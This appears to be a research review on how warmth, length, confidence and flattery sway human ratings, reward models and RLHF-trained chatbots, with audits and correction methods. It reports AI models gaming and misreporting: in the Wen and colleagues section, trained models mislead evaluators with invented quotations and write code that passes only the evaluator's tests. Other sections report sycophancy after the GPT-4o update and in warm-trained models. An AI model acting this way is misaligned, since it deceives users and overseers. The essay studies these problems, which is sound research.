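The flood-defence experiment by Yazan and colleagues had the opposite result. The 407 participants decided whether to approve the budget that experts had recommended, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Then they talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

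The researchers wrote the chatbot's arguments in advance and used the same ones throughout, but varied the warmth and tailoring of its answers. The warm version opened with praise for the question and added emojis. The tailored version explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

| | Perceived warmth (1 to 7) | Drop in confidence in the experts | Approvers who switched to rejection |
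|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 4.24 | 11.5 points | 60.3% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.73 | 4.4 points | 54.2% |
| Warm, not tailored | 5.37 | 4.0 points | 57.5% |
| Warm, tailored | 5.46 | 8.2 points | 56.4% |

When answers were not tailored to the participant, warmth made the chatbot 7.7 points less persuasive after adjustment for differences between participants (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.3). When answers were tailored, warmth seemed to make it 4.0 points more persuasive, but this was not statistically significant. Averaged over both versions, the effect of warmth was −1.9 points (interval −6.5 to 2.8). The experiment therefore shows that warmth made untailored answers less persuasive, but not that it makes chatbots less persuasive in general.

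The study also found no sign of a halo effect. Without tailoring, the warm chatbot scored 1.1 points higher for warmth than the neutral one, but people did not trust it more. Emotional trust was almost the same (4.56 against 4.60), and "competent trust" was slightly lower (4.87 against 5.09), though not significantly. The competent trust scale measured whether people thought the chatbot was honest, unbiased and had integrity, so it might not have detected a halo effect on how knowledgeable the chatbot seemed.

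Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations, none of which they tested. People judging a budget may have wanted accuracy, and the neutral chatbot may have seemed cold but competent. The warm chatbot's praise may have looked like an attempt to win them over, and its emojis may have looked unprofessional. Warmth did better in tailored answers, perhaps because personal references suit a warm chatbot but seem odd from a neutral one.

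Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people approved the budget, but the estimate is imprecise because only about 70 people in each group had approved it at first. When answers were not tailored, the share who switched was 2.8 percentage points lower with the warm chatbot, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 19 points lower to 13 points higher. The experiment could therefore have missed even a fairly large effect on decisions.

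### Why the results differ

The studies may disagree partly because they tested different kinds of warmth. A cheerful greeting with an emoji takes no effort and could open any answer, whereas the Reddit answers that people found empathetic also acknowledged feelings and responded to the particular person. Yazan and colleagues suggest that future experiments use empathy and responsiveness. But the kind of warmth can't explain all of the disagreement, because praise and emojis increased agreement in *The Decision to Verify* and reduced persuasion in the flood-defence experiment.

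Those two tasks were very different. In the quiz, the chatbot supplied facts, and people who found conflicting sources had to choose between them. A friendly manner could have influenced that choice. In the other experiment, the chatbot argued against experts, and compliments from someone arguing a case can arouse suspicion.

The neutral chatbots were also fairly warm, averaging 4.78 in the quiz and 4.49 in the flood-defence experiment on warmth scales from 1 to 7. Comparing the warmer chatbots with curt ones might have shown a larger effect.

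Personal worry may matter more than any of this. The city in the flood-defence experiment was fictional, as were the investors, and the people who read about ginger and chemotherapy had picked a ready-made question. Someone frightened about their own health might respond far more to a kind answer, and the comfort would benefit them regardless of its effect on the ratings. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* cites an experiment in which people felt more heard by a chatbot's replies than by human ones when they did not know the source, but felt less heard by the chatbot when they did.

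Warmth or a similar quality raised ratings of credibility and willingness to use an adviser, but its effects on decisions were mixed or uncertain. Yazan and colleagues point out that a shift of a few points in confidence may be too small to change a yes-or-no decision. A company that collects only thumbs-up clicks could therefore see a strong preference for warm answers even if people follow them no more often than plain ones.

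An experiment could separate several of these explanations by putting three different openings before the same advice about ibuprofen and warfarin:

| Style | Opening |
|---|---|
| Plain | You asked about taking ibuprofen for back pain. |
| Cheerful | Great question, and I'm so happy to help! |
| Caring | A sore back can really wear you down. |

Each opening has eight words and would come before both the correct and the wrong advice. If warmth creates a halo effect, the chatbot should seem more knowledgeable after either warm opening. If people distrust flattery, it should seem less knowledgeable only after the cheerful one. One group of raters would judge the chatbot's knowledge and another its kindness, and both groups would say whether they would take the tablet.

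Half of the raters should have a sore back when they rate the advice. If the caring opening makes those raters more willing to take the tablet after the wrong advice, but has no such effect on the others, then experiments on people with nothing to worry about underestimate the danger of warmth.

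## Checking what preference training has learned from the ratings

A company that trains a chatbot on ratings can check for style effects in both the reward model, which scores answers during training, and the trained chatbot. Training can change a chatbot's style a good deal even when raters care much more about correctness.

### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that only the difference between two scores affects how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

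**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))**

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, raters should choose each one half the time. If A scores one point higher, they should choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88% of the time. Engineers adjust the reward model until its scores fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of correctness and the four cues:

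**r = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × length + w₃ × fluency + w₄ × confidence + w₅ × warmth**

A real reward model is a neural network that processes the whole text, so it contains no such list of weights, but the sum is a useful approximation.

While the chatbot learns to score highly, a penalty keeps it close to its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is the starting chatbot with its answers reweighted:

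**new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)**

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 0.5, a one-point lead in score multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 7.4. Real training only approximates this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the same result but uses β for the inverse of the penalty's strength. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual technical name for this kind of training.

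### Why a weak preference can have a large effect

Take one feature, x, such as length. Suppose that across the chatbot's possible answers to a question it follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, independently of the other features. If its weight is w, reweighting multiplies its bell curve by e^(wx/β). Completing the square gives:

**e^(−(x − μ)² / 2s²) × e^(wx/β) = constant × e^(−(x − μ − ws²/β)² / 2s²)**

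The right-hand side is the same bell curve with its centre moved, so:

**shift in the mean = w × s² / β**

The shift depends on the variance, s², because training selects among answers the chatbot already gives some of the time. If all of its answers were equally correct, training it to prefer correct answers would not make them more correct.

In this invented example, one point of correctness separates a wrong answer from a right one, and the unit of length is 100 words:

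| | Correctness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation | 0.3 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 1 |
| Shift in the mean | 0.09/β | 0.30/β |
| Shift if β is 0.2 | 0.45 points | 150 words |

Raters value one point of correctness more than three times as much as 100 extra words, yet in those units preference training shifts length more than three times as far as correctness. That comparison depends on the units, and in standard deviations both features shift equally, by 0.3/β. Correctness doesn't shift more than length on either scale, even though raters gave it more weight.

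The imbalance is worse for a more accurate chatbot. If the standard deviation of correctness is only 0.1, correctness shifts by 0.01/β, or 0.1/β standard deviations, which is a third of the shift in length. This may well happen with a good chatbot on common questions, since it nearly always gets them right but could answer in 50 words or 500.

Shapira and colleagues give a more general rule that does not require normal distributions or independent features. When training is weak, the shift in any feature is roughly its covariance with the reward, divided by β as defined here. A feature with no weight of its own in the reward will therefore shift if it tends to occur with one that raters like.

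For a yes-or-no feature, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, the rule becomes:

**shift ≈ p × (1 − p) × reward gap / β**

Here p is the share of answers that have the feature before training, and the reward gap is how much higher those answers score on average than answers without it. With a gap of 0.2 and β at 1, a chatbot that agrees with the mistake half the time will do so about 5 percentage points more often after training. For one that agrees 2% of the time, the increase is only 0.4 points. A chatbot that already rarely agrees with the mistake is therefore fairly safe, at least while training is weak.

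### How a cue takes credit for correctness

A cue can earn reward even when no rater cares about it. Suppose that pharmacists compare pairs of answers about drug interactions, one right and one wrong, and always choose the right one. The longer answer happens to be right in 60 of every 100 pairs. A reward model that has no way to check the pharmacology, but can detect length, will fit the choices best by giving longer answers a higher score:

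**ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41**

If the chatbot wrote the long version half the time before training, it will do so 98% of the time after training with β at 0.1. Statisticians call the underlying problem omitted-variable bias, because the estimated effect of length includes the effect of a variable missing from the model.

The reward model's reliance on length was reasonable for the original answers, in which length had some cue validity. But the chatbot can also lengthen its answers by padding them, which doesn't make a claim about warfarin true. Padding therefore lowers the cue validity of length, while the reward for length stays the same. Hiring more careful raters would not prevent this, since the pharmacists in the example made no mistakes.

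### How to audit a reward model

An auditor can also run the 2 × 2 test for human raters on a reward model. Suppose the warm wrong answer about ibuprofen scores 0.3 points more than the plain correct one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would choose the wrong answer only 57% of the time, but training with β at 0.1 would multiply the ratio of its probability to the correct answer's by 20.

The auditor should report the average difference in score as well as the share of pairs that the styled answer wins. Answers that flatter the user could win nine pairs out of ten by 0.41 points each, lose the tenth by 4.60, and so score lower on average. Under weak training, the average difference determines whether the model learns to flatter more or less. Under strong training, as Shapira and colleagues point out, a few exceptionally high scores can outweigh the average.

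People should judge the same pairs of answers that the reward model scores. If both rate the styled answer higher, the reward model has learned the raters' preference, and the ratings need correcting. If only the reward model rates it higher, the problem came from how engineers fitted the model to the ratings.

### Early evidence on length and assertiveness

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues traced the influence of length from the preference comparisons to the trained model. They used Llama 7B, a small and now outdated model, and three sets of preferences: one from people comparing answers to general questions, one from upvotes on technical answers, and one from software that labelled conversations.

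| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

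People comparing answers to general questions barely favoured the longer one, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. A reward model with little other information to use can rely heavily and consistently on length, even when length only weakly predicts which answer a rater will choose.

Singhal and colleagues found signs of a preference for length in the training process. Their reward models gave the two answers in most pairs nearly equal scores. When a model strongly favoured one answer, it was usually the longer one, including in most of the pairs the model got badly wrong.

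They then discarded the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Simulated raters preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on general questions and 64% on conversations, compared with 58% and 63% after ordinary training. These raters were language models and may have favoured length themselves. But picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model did worse, at 48% on general questions and 52% on conversations, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. So training for length must have changed something else too, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive.

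The early evidence on assertiveness concerns ratings more than reward models. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, ratings of quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68, and crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The correlation alone doesn't show that assertiveness raised the quality ratings, since better answers may also sound more assertive.

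In a separate analysis, refusing to answer lowered the overall rating more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors did. Training a model on such ratings would reward guessing over answering "I don't know."

Their evidence that preference training makes models more assertive is preliminary. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. But the models also differed in many other ways, and most of the tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

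### Where reward models and people disagree

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran an audit of the kind described above on length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote each answer to add the cue, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because rewriting also introduces other changes. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

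The four reward models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer answer 60.1% of the time. Their choices still matched people's most often on lists, conflicting with the majority in only about 15% of pairs, because people liked lists too. For jargon and vagueness, their choices conflicted with people's in more than half of the pairs. Across all five cues, the reward models tended to choose the answer with more of the cue (average correlation +0.36), while people had a slight tendency to choose the one with less (−0.12).

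In the data used to train these reward models, when only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated jargon in their own pairs, people liked the answers with jargon less. One possible cause is that jargon accompanies expertise in ordinary answers, and a reward model that can't separate the two will give higher scores for the jargon.

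Sycophancy was an exception to this pattern, because the reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did. The researchers also tested general-purpose models as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and these chose the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A company that replaces human raters with such a judge could therefore get more flattery.

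The pairs were not perfectly matched. In one example, the short answer says that exercise "improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress". The long one also recommends at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day and mentions cortisol, so it has more detail and jargon as well as more words. The audit also left out warmth and confident tone, and all four reward models were trained on the same collection of data.

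### Audits from 2026

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and found that they still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Scores also depended on the order of the answers and on whether the text had the style of a particular model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that redundant whitespace and invented supporting details can also raise a score.

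Some reward models judge content poorly when they can't rely on style. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many scored little better than chance on the hardest part of RM-Bench, an earlier test that controls for style.

Rewritten pairs can look artificial, so *BiasReducer* (2026) uses real ones. Its test set contains 1,000 pairs from a public website where people compare chatbots. In each pair, one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but the person preferred the shorter one. A reward model that favors longer answers will do badly on this test. One that always picked the shorter answer would get a perfect score, though, so an auditor also needs pairs in which people preferred the longer answer. The choices also show only what people preferred, since nobody checked which answer was correct.

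These audits all look for cues someone has already thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates possible explanations for a reward model's choices and tests them by editing the answers. Using 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, it identified six possible faults in that model, each more specific than "length" or "confidence".

Shapira and colleagues tested whether an audit predicts what happens when a model's answers are selected for high reward. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score.

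The researchers then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the mistake on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and reduced it on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others, and an average across all questions could hide both changes.

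### Stated confidence after training

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how stated confidence affects reward models' scores. They used pairs of answers that differed only in an added confidence score, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether people had originally preferred or rejected the answer.

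The models' confidence scores also rose after preference training. Before training, two small models gave a wide range of scores on a set of common-sense questions. Afterwards, nearly all their scores were near the top of the scale.

It is less clear that ordinary preference training made calibration worse. Leng and colleagues write that it did, but in their results for Llama 3 8B, calibration error fell in nine of twelve tests. Rising accuracy can explain much of this. On school mathematics problems solved step by step, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence must have been about 98% before training and nearly 100% after, so calibration improved because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

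But when the researchers asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-question training prompts, so that the reward model could act on those scores, calibration error was higher than before preference training in nine of the twelve tests. A strong bias found in an audit of a reward model can thus have little effect until training lets the chatbot exploit it.

These models are old and small, and a confidence score at the end of an answer is not the same as a confident tone. A reward model can also detect "Confidence: 9" much more easily than the difference between "may" and "will".

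### More convincing without being more correct

Preference training can also make wrong answers harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program.

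The evaluators had relevant experience, so they were not typical lay raters. For the questions, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had the passage and three minutes to decide. For the programs, ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes and could run tests. The researchers paid them more for correct judgements.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
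|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted, before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |
| Evaluators' error rate, before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate, after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The general reward model was trained on people's choices on a public comparison website, and the task-specific one on judgements of similar arguments. With the task-specific model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

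As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead. The model gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This indicates that the reward caused the damage, rather than further training itself.

The trained model's arguments were more consistent and used cherry-picked or invented evidence. One answer included made-up quotations full of economic figures, and an evaluator agreed with it because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". This resembles persuasion by bad reasons more than by padding or warmth, though Wen and colleagues did not isolate any single cue.

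In the programming experiment, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so instead of using ratings they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the evaluators' own checks. In one example, the trained model wrote an incorrect program that passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but looked worse because it failed the evaluator's first test.

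### The GPT-4o update

The best-known deployed chatbot to change in this way is GPT-4o, after an April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew. In its early assessment, OpenAI blamed the combination of a weakened main reward signal and a new signal from users' clicks.

The reward formula shows how this could happen. Suppose that the main signal gives flattery a weight of −0.2 and the clicks give it +0.5, and that engineers multiply the click signal by k before adding it. The total weight is then:

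**−0.2 + 0.5 × k**

Flattery loses reward as long as k is below 0.4. If other changes halve the main signal's weight to −0.1, the limit falls to 0.2. With k at 0.3, each change alone would be harmless, but together they would reward flattery. These numbers are invented, and the company's account doesn't give the real ones.

Clicks may be a particularly risky source of ratings because users judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that someone who asks a question based on a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that shares it, whereas an independent rater may not. They did not test this.

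### Training chatbots to be warm

The most thorough study of warmth in training is Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies to sound warmer without changing the facts or meaning. They then trained Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o itself on the warmer replies.

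The researchers tested each model before and after warm training on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warm training raised error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average for any of the four tests.

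Errors rose further when the researchers added a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the question:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the chatbot, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

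In one example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, and the warm one sympathises and agrees.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Warm models wrote shorter replies than the originals (734 characters on average, compared with 877), but adjusting for length reduced the effect only slightly, to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a company that ran only these tests could miss the problem.

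The most important check was cold training, in which the researchers trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and they made consistently fewer errors than the warm models. Training on rewritten conversations therefore doesn't in itself make a model less accurate. Instructing the models to be warm, without training them, also tended to cause errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

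Part of the effect may come from the researchers' definition of warmth, which includes validating language as well as empathy and informality. A model trained to validate users may also validate their mistakes, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of putting a kind sentence before an honest correction. The rewriting could also have changed some facts despite the instructions, and the researchers compared only 50 random replies with the originals.

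This training used no ratings. The models imitated warm replies written by another model, so the experiment shows that making a chatbot warmer can make it less accurate, but not that ratings make chatbots warmer. For ratings to cause the same damage, raters would have to favor warm replies, the reward model would have to learn that preference, and training with that reward model would have to make the chatbot warmer. The experiments with human raters give mixed support for the first step. On the second step, the audits described here tested flattery and agreement but did not test warmth separately.

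### Other sources of the same style

A chatbot may be long-winded, confident or warm for reasons unrelated to ratings. Language models first learn from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, so Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and agreement may be linked in a model before preference training starts. Reward models can also inherit leanings, because engineers usually build them from existing language models. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that these inherited leanings include value orientations, such as how much a model favours individual agency over connection with others.

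Companies also choose a chatbot's style on purpose. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a guide in which OpenAI asks for "empathetic" and "engaging" models, and Anthropic's aim of a "warm relationship" with users. Replika and Character.ai design their chatbots for friendship and romance. A chatbot that follows guidance like this would sound warm even if raters didn't care about warmth.

To find out how much ratings contribute to a chatbot's style, a developer can compare the model's answers to the same questions before and after preference training, as Singhal and colleagues did for length and Leng and colleagues did for confidence. But any difference could also come from a style guide applied at the same stage. A better test would be to train two copies from the same starting point, one on the original ratings and one on ratings in which warmth, for example, no longer predicts which answer wins.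 If only the first copy becomes warmer, the link between warmth and winning in the ratings is the likely cause. Outsiders can't run this test on most commercial chatbots because companies seldom publish the intermediate models or the details of their training.

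## Correcting ratings and training for style

Researchers can correct for style when they report ratings, when they collect them, or when they train a reward model on them. Correcting at the reporting stage takes the least work because it uses existing ratings.

### Adjusting win rates for length

AlpacaEval is an automatic test from 2023 in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline chatbot. A chatbot's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. The judge tended to choose longer answers, which made the test easy to manipulate. The baseline was a version of GPT-4, so its ordinary answers scored 50% by definition. Asking the same model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

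Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what each win rate would be if the two chatbots' answers were equally long. They used logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of winning (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing):

**log-odds = model + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + instruction**

The "model" term measures how much better the chatbot is than the baseline, and the "instruction" term allows for some tasks being harder than others. The weight of length is φ, and the standard deviation of the length differences is s. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from another paragraph. Setting the length term to zero and converting the log-odds back into a percentage gives the length-controlled win rate.

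In this invented example, chatbot A beats chatbot B in 60% of 1,000 comparisons:

| | Comparisons | A wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 65% | 0.619 |
| B's answer is longer | 200 | 40% | −0.405 |
| All | 1,000 | 60% | |

To keep the arithmetic simple, count length as +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is, and ignore differences between instructions. The regression then has two unknowns, a for the model and φ for length:

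**a + φ = 0.619**

**a − φ = −0.405**

The solution is a = 0.107 and φ = 0.512. With the length term at zero, A's win rate is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.107)), or 52.7%. Most of A's lead was associated with its tendency to write the longer answer.

After the correction for length, GPT-4's win rates for concise and detailed answers were 41.9% and 51.6%, a much narrower range than before. An older version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places on the leaderboard, while open models that had gone through preference training fell the most. The leaderboard's correlation with a ranking based on people's votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although chance could explain the increase (p = 0.07). Those votes had no correction for length, so the AI judge had probably overvalued length even more than people did.

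Changes in answer length can still distort a win rate corrected by a regression like this. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness, and correcting for length raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting how much the length term could explain reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also found that one model's corrected win rate could vary between 23% and 29% when it was told to write longer or shorter answers.

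### Style control on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style terms to the Bradley–Terry model that produces its rankings:

**log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄**

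The z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and each γ is the weight of that feature in people's votes. The length term uses the relative difference:

**(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)**

Dividing the difference in length between two answers by their combined length gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although the difference is 20 tokens in both cases.

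Length had by far the largest effect of the four. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which first published the analysis, found that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the method to emojis and tone, using a language model to classify each chatbot's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When the regression included tone and emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose. This suggests that warmth wins votes in ordinary use, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment because a cheerful chatbot may also be better in other ways. Many of the votes also concern jokes or stories rather than advice.

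Arena was still correcting its rankings by regression in 2026. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it added two more terms that May, one for a tendency to favour the answer on the left and one for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier answers in the conversation. Scale AI's rival ranking adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

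The right correction may depend on the subject. In August 2025 Arena went back to the ordinary model for rating chatbots that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. It has since added leaderboards for medicine, law and finance, where the effects of style could also differ.

### When longer answers are more complete

Li and colleagues warn that length may correlate with quality, in which case adjusting for length also removes some of the credit for quality. If chatbot A's answers in the example are longer because they list the signs of bleeding, 52.7% understates how useful A is.

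Health benchmarks show how much can depend on the adjustment. OpenAI's HealthBench scores answers to health questions against rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer should and shouldn't contain. Its version for professionals introduced this correction:

**adjusted score = score − c × (characters − 2,000)**

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, applies the formula to a medical model and its competitors. On HealthBench Hard, the most difficult part of the original test, each 1,000 characters above 2,000 costs 7.84 points out of 100. The size of each adjustment also reveals the average length of the answers:

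| Model | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 25.25 | 4,100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.59 | 41.21 | 1,700 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 | 2,800 |
| Gemma 4 31B, from which NAVER made KMed | 22.95 | 18.50 | 2,600 |

KMed falls from first place to third. NAVER's training, which rewarded rubric points and did not limit length, raised the model's score by 18.9 points before adjustment but only 6.8 after it. The adjusted figure depends heavily on the length penalty, c. On the professional version, the penalty is only 2.94 points per 1,000 extra characters, and at that rate the improvement on HealthBench Hard would have been 14.4 points. Neither figure shows how much of the extra text was padding.

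Too strong a length penalty encourages answers that leave things out. *MDIA* (2026), a report on another medical system, found that the system's answers of under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47 on the rubric because they omitted important content, while those of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) helps explain why length is hard to adjust for. When AI judges graded answers against a rubric, longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with typical correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 between length and score. But the two models that wrote the answers had almost the same average scores (0.875 and 0.868), even though one used more than twice as many characters as the other. The judges were rewarding answers for covering more rubric points, and those answers were usually longer.

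A regression on votes can make the same distinction if experts first count the important points in each answer. With that count as a separate term, the length coefficient no longer includes the value of those points.

### Changing the rating form

Researchers can instead try to keep style from influencing the ratings. Showing raters two answers of similar length removes length as a cue, as long as no one has cut important content to match them.

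Pairs of answers matched for length are less useful for training. They contain no information about how length should affect the score, so a reward model trained on them may still favour long answers if the language model it is built on already does. Adding pairs of unequal length in which the longer answer wins half the time would discourage this, but it would also discourage the reward model from using length where it does indicate quality.

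Asking about correctness and manner separately can improve ratings, but it may not help laypeople much, because a question about accuracy can't help people who don't know the answer. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, first published in 2023, had crowdworkers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating accuracy, helpfulness and language separately improved the language models' judgements, especially on facts, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers'.

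Instructions can at least discourage raters from guessing. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice, tells its raters that length does not indicate quality. They must judge whether a reasonable user could find the answer to the main question and act on it. Raters torn between two very different scores must flag the answer for review and explain the difficulty. They record factual errors in a separate notes field.

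A "cannot tell" option can further reduce the effect of style on ratings. Suppose 100 people compare a plain, correct answer about taking ibuprofen with warfarin to a warm, wrong one. Forty know about the interaction and choose the correct answer. Of the 60 who don't, 42 choose the warm one, so the correct answer wins by only 58 votes to 42. If 50 of those 60 had said they could not tell, and the other ten had split in the same proportions, the correct answer would have won 43 to 7.

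Researchers should record "cannot tell" separately from a tie. Bharadwaj and colleagues let their raters choose "Tie" when there was no difference between two answers, and asked them to justify every choice. A tie is evidence that the answers are equally good, so a reward model can learn from it. But if researchers recorded the votes of the 50 people who could not tell as ties, the reward model would learn that a dangerous answer is nearly as good as a safe one. They should leave those votes out of training but keep them to identify which questions need an expert.

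Letting raters say that they can't tell works only for those who realise that they don't know. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, long explanations made people more confident in both right and wrong answers, so length could also make raters less willing to admit that they can't tell.

Fact-checking aids directly address raters' lack of knowledge. A rating form could link to the official leaflet for warfarin, for example, but raters may not open it. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, only about half of those offered an optional check used it. Access to a source may not be enough, since the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had the relevant passage and still accepted many wrong answers. A short extract that settles the question would be easier to use than a whole document, but someone who knows the subject has to choose it.

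### Retraining the reward model

If the ratings already favour a cue, engineers can add training pairs that teach the reward model to ignore it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a particular cue, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to add the cue to the answer that people had rejected. They kept the other answer labelled as the preferred one. After training on these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

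The method overcorrected for two other cues. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured either cue more than people did, so there was no excess preference to remove. The design also makes overcorrection likely because the cue appears only in losing answers, so a reward model can learn to penalise it.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds ties to the reward model's training data. It pairs two answers with a question that neither addresses and labels them equally good. Scoring one higher for its bullet points then counts as an error, so the model learns that formatting has no value without relevant content.

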